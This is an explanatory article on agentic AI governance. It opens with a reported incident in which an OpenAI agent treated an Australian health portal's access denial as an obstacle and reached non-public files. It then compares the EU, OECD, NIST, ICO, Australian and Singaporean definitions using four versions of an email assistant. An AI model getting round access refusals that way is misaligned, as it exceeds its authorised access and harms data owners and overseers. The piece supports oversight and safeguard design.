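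The agent's task was to look things up, so its developers presumably expected it to read what websites made available and stop where a site denied access. Two separate limits failed. The portal, which ran on a dated system, left its non-public files accessible, and the agent treated the denial as an obstacle to its task. "Our models took actions we did not intend," OpenAI said in a statement.

A list of approved websites would probably not have prevented this, because an official statistics portal is the kind of site it would include. OpenAI's models also visited three other Australian government sites, and Marles said those visits were entirely normal. A better limit would have responded to refusals, for instance by stopping the agent after a few and calling a person. Claude Code has such a rule for its own reviewer and returns to manual approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in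 a row or 20 in a session. A similar rule for outside websites would have to recognize refusals, which can look like ordinary technical errors.

Nobody noticed the failure at the time. OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the first notification went to a general inbox at the agency that runs the portal, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the notification didn't come until September 10 and asked why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Delays like this explain why OWASP's list, as HUMAN Security describes it, pairs least agency with "strong observability", the ability to see what agents do, why, and with which tools.

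### How official texts draw the line

Governments and regulators have to decide which systems their rules and advice apply to. The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" and adds that it may show "adaptiveness" after deployment. The Act's recitals explain autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as the ability to learn and change while in use. The Act's definition closely follows one from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's original 2019 version mentioned autonomy but not adaptiveness. A 2023 revision added adaptiveness and dropped the requirement that humans define the system's objectives.

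All four email assistants are AI systems under both definitions. Adaptiveness is optional, so D's ability to learn doesn't affect whether the Act covers it. The Act's strictest duties for AI systems in use depend mainly on what a system is for. An assistant that screens job applicants could count as high-risk, and would then need human oversight, while one that arranges deliveries normally wouldn't count as high-risk.

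The US government's standards institute, NIST, uses a narrower definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model with scaffolding that gives it tools to take a range of discretionary actions. It covers only systems that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and excludes chatbots that aren't set up to act autonomously.

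Versions B, C and D can cause such changes by sending email. B counts even though it waits for confirmation, since the request concerns what a system is capable of. Version A is borderline because its saved drafts are lasting changes in the user's mailbox but affect nobody else until she sends one. D's notes don't count if they are part of the agent system, although they may affect many later emails.

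In a report on agentic AI that it says is not guidance, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects such systems to show four capabilities to some extent: perception, planning, action, and learning and memory. It excludes narrow agents that can't learn and implement new approaches, as well as hypothetical systems that match humans at everything. D has all four capabilities. A, B and C can adapt to an unusual request within a session but keep nothing from it, so whether they qualify depends on how long learning has to last. D already rewrites its own prompts, which the ICO treats as a possible future development.

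The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners distinguish agentic systems from ordinary language models by underspecified objectives, autonomous action, goal-directed behaviour and long-term planning. Three of these are also among Chan and colleagues' characteristics of agency. The agencies add that such systems are meant to work without continuous human intervention, as B does between confirmations.

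| Text | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and OECD: is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and adaptive |
| NIST: can it cause lasting outside changes? | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ICO: does it have all four capabilities? | Learns only within a session | Learns only within a session | Learns only within a session | Yes |
| Five countries' agencies: is it agentic? | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes |

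None of these definitions clearly separates B from C. That is reasonable for deciding what to regulate or study, because an owner can turn one into the other in a moment. But readers can't tell from the term "agentic system" how closely anyone supervises the system.

The agencies pay more attention to supervision in the advice that accompanies the definitions. They recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and one of their examples of overly broad permissions is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Most mailboxes contain some sensitive information, so a strict reader might rule out even version A, which can't send anything. That seems too cautious for A, but it is a sensible starting point for D.

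Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, comes closest to the difference between B and C. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and adding checkpoints where a person must approve significant actions. Since people approve so many requests without reading them, there should be few checkpoints. The email assistant's user could require one for any message that changes a price, a contract or a bank account, and let the acknowledgements go out without review.
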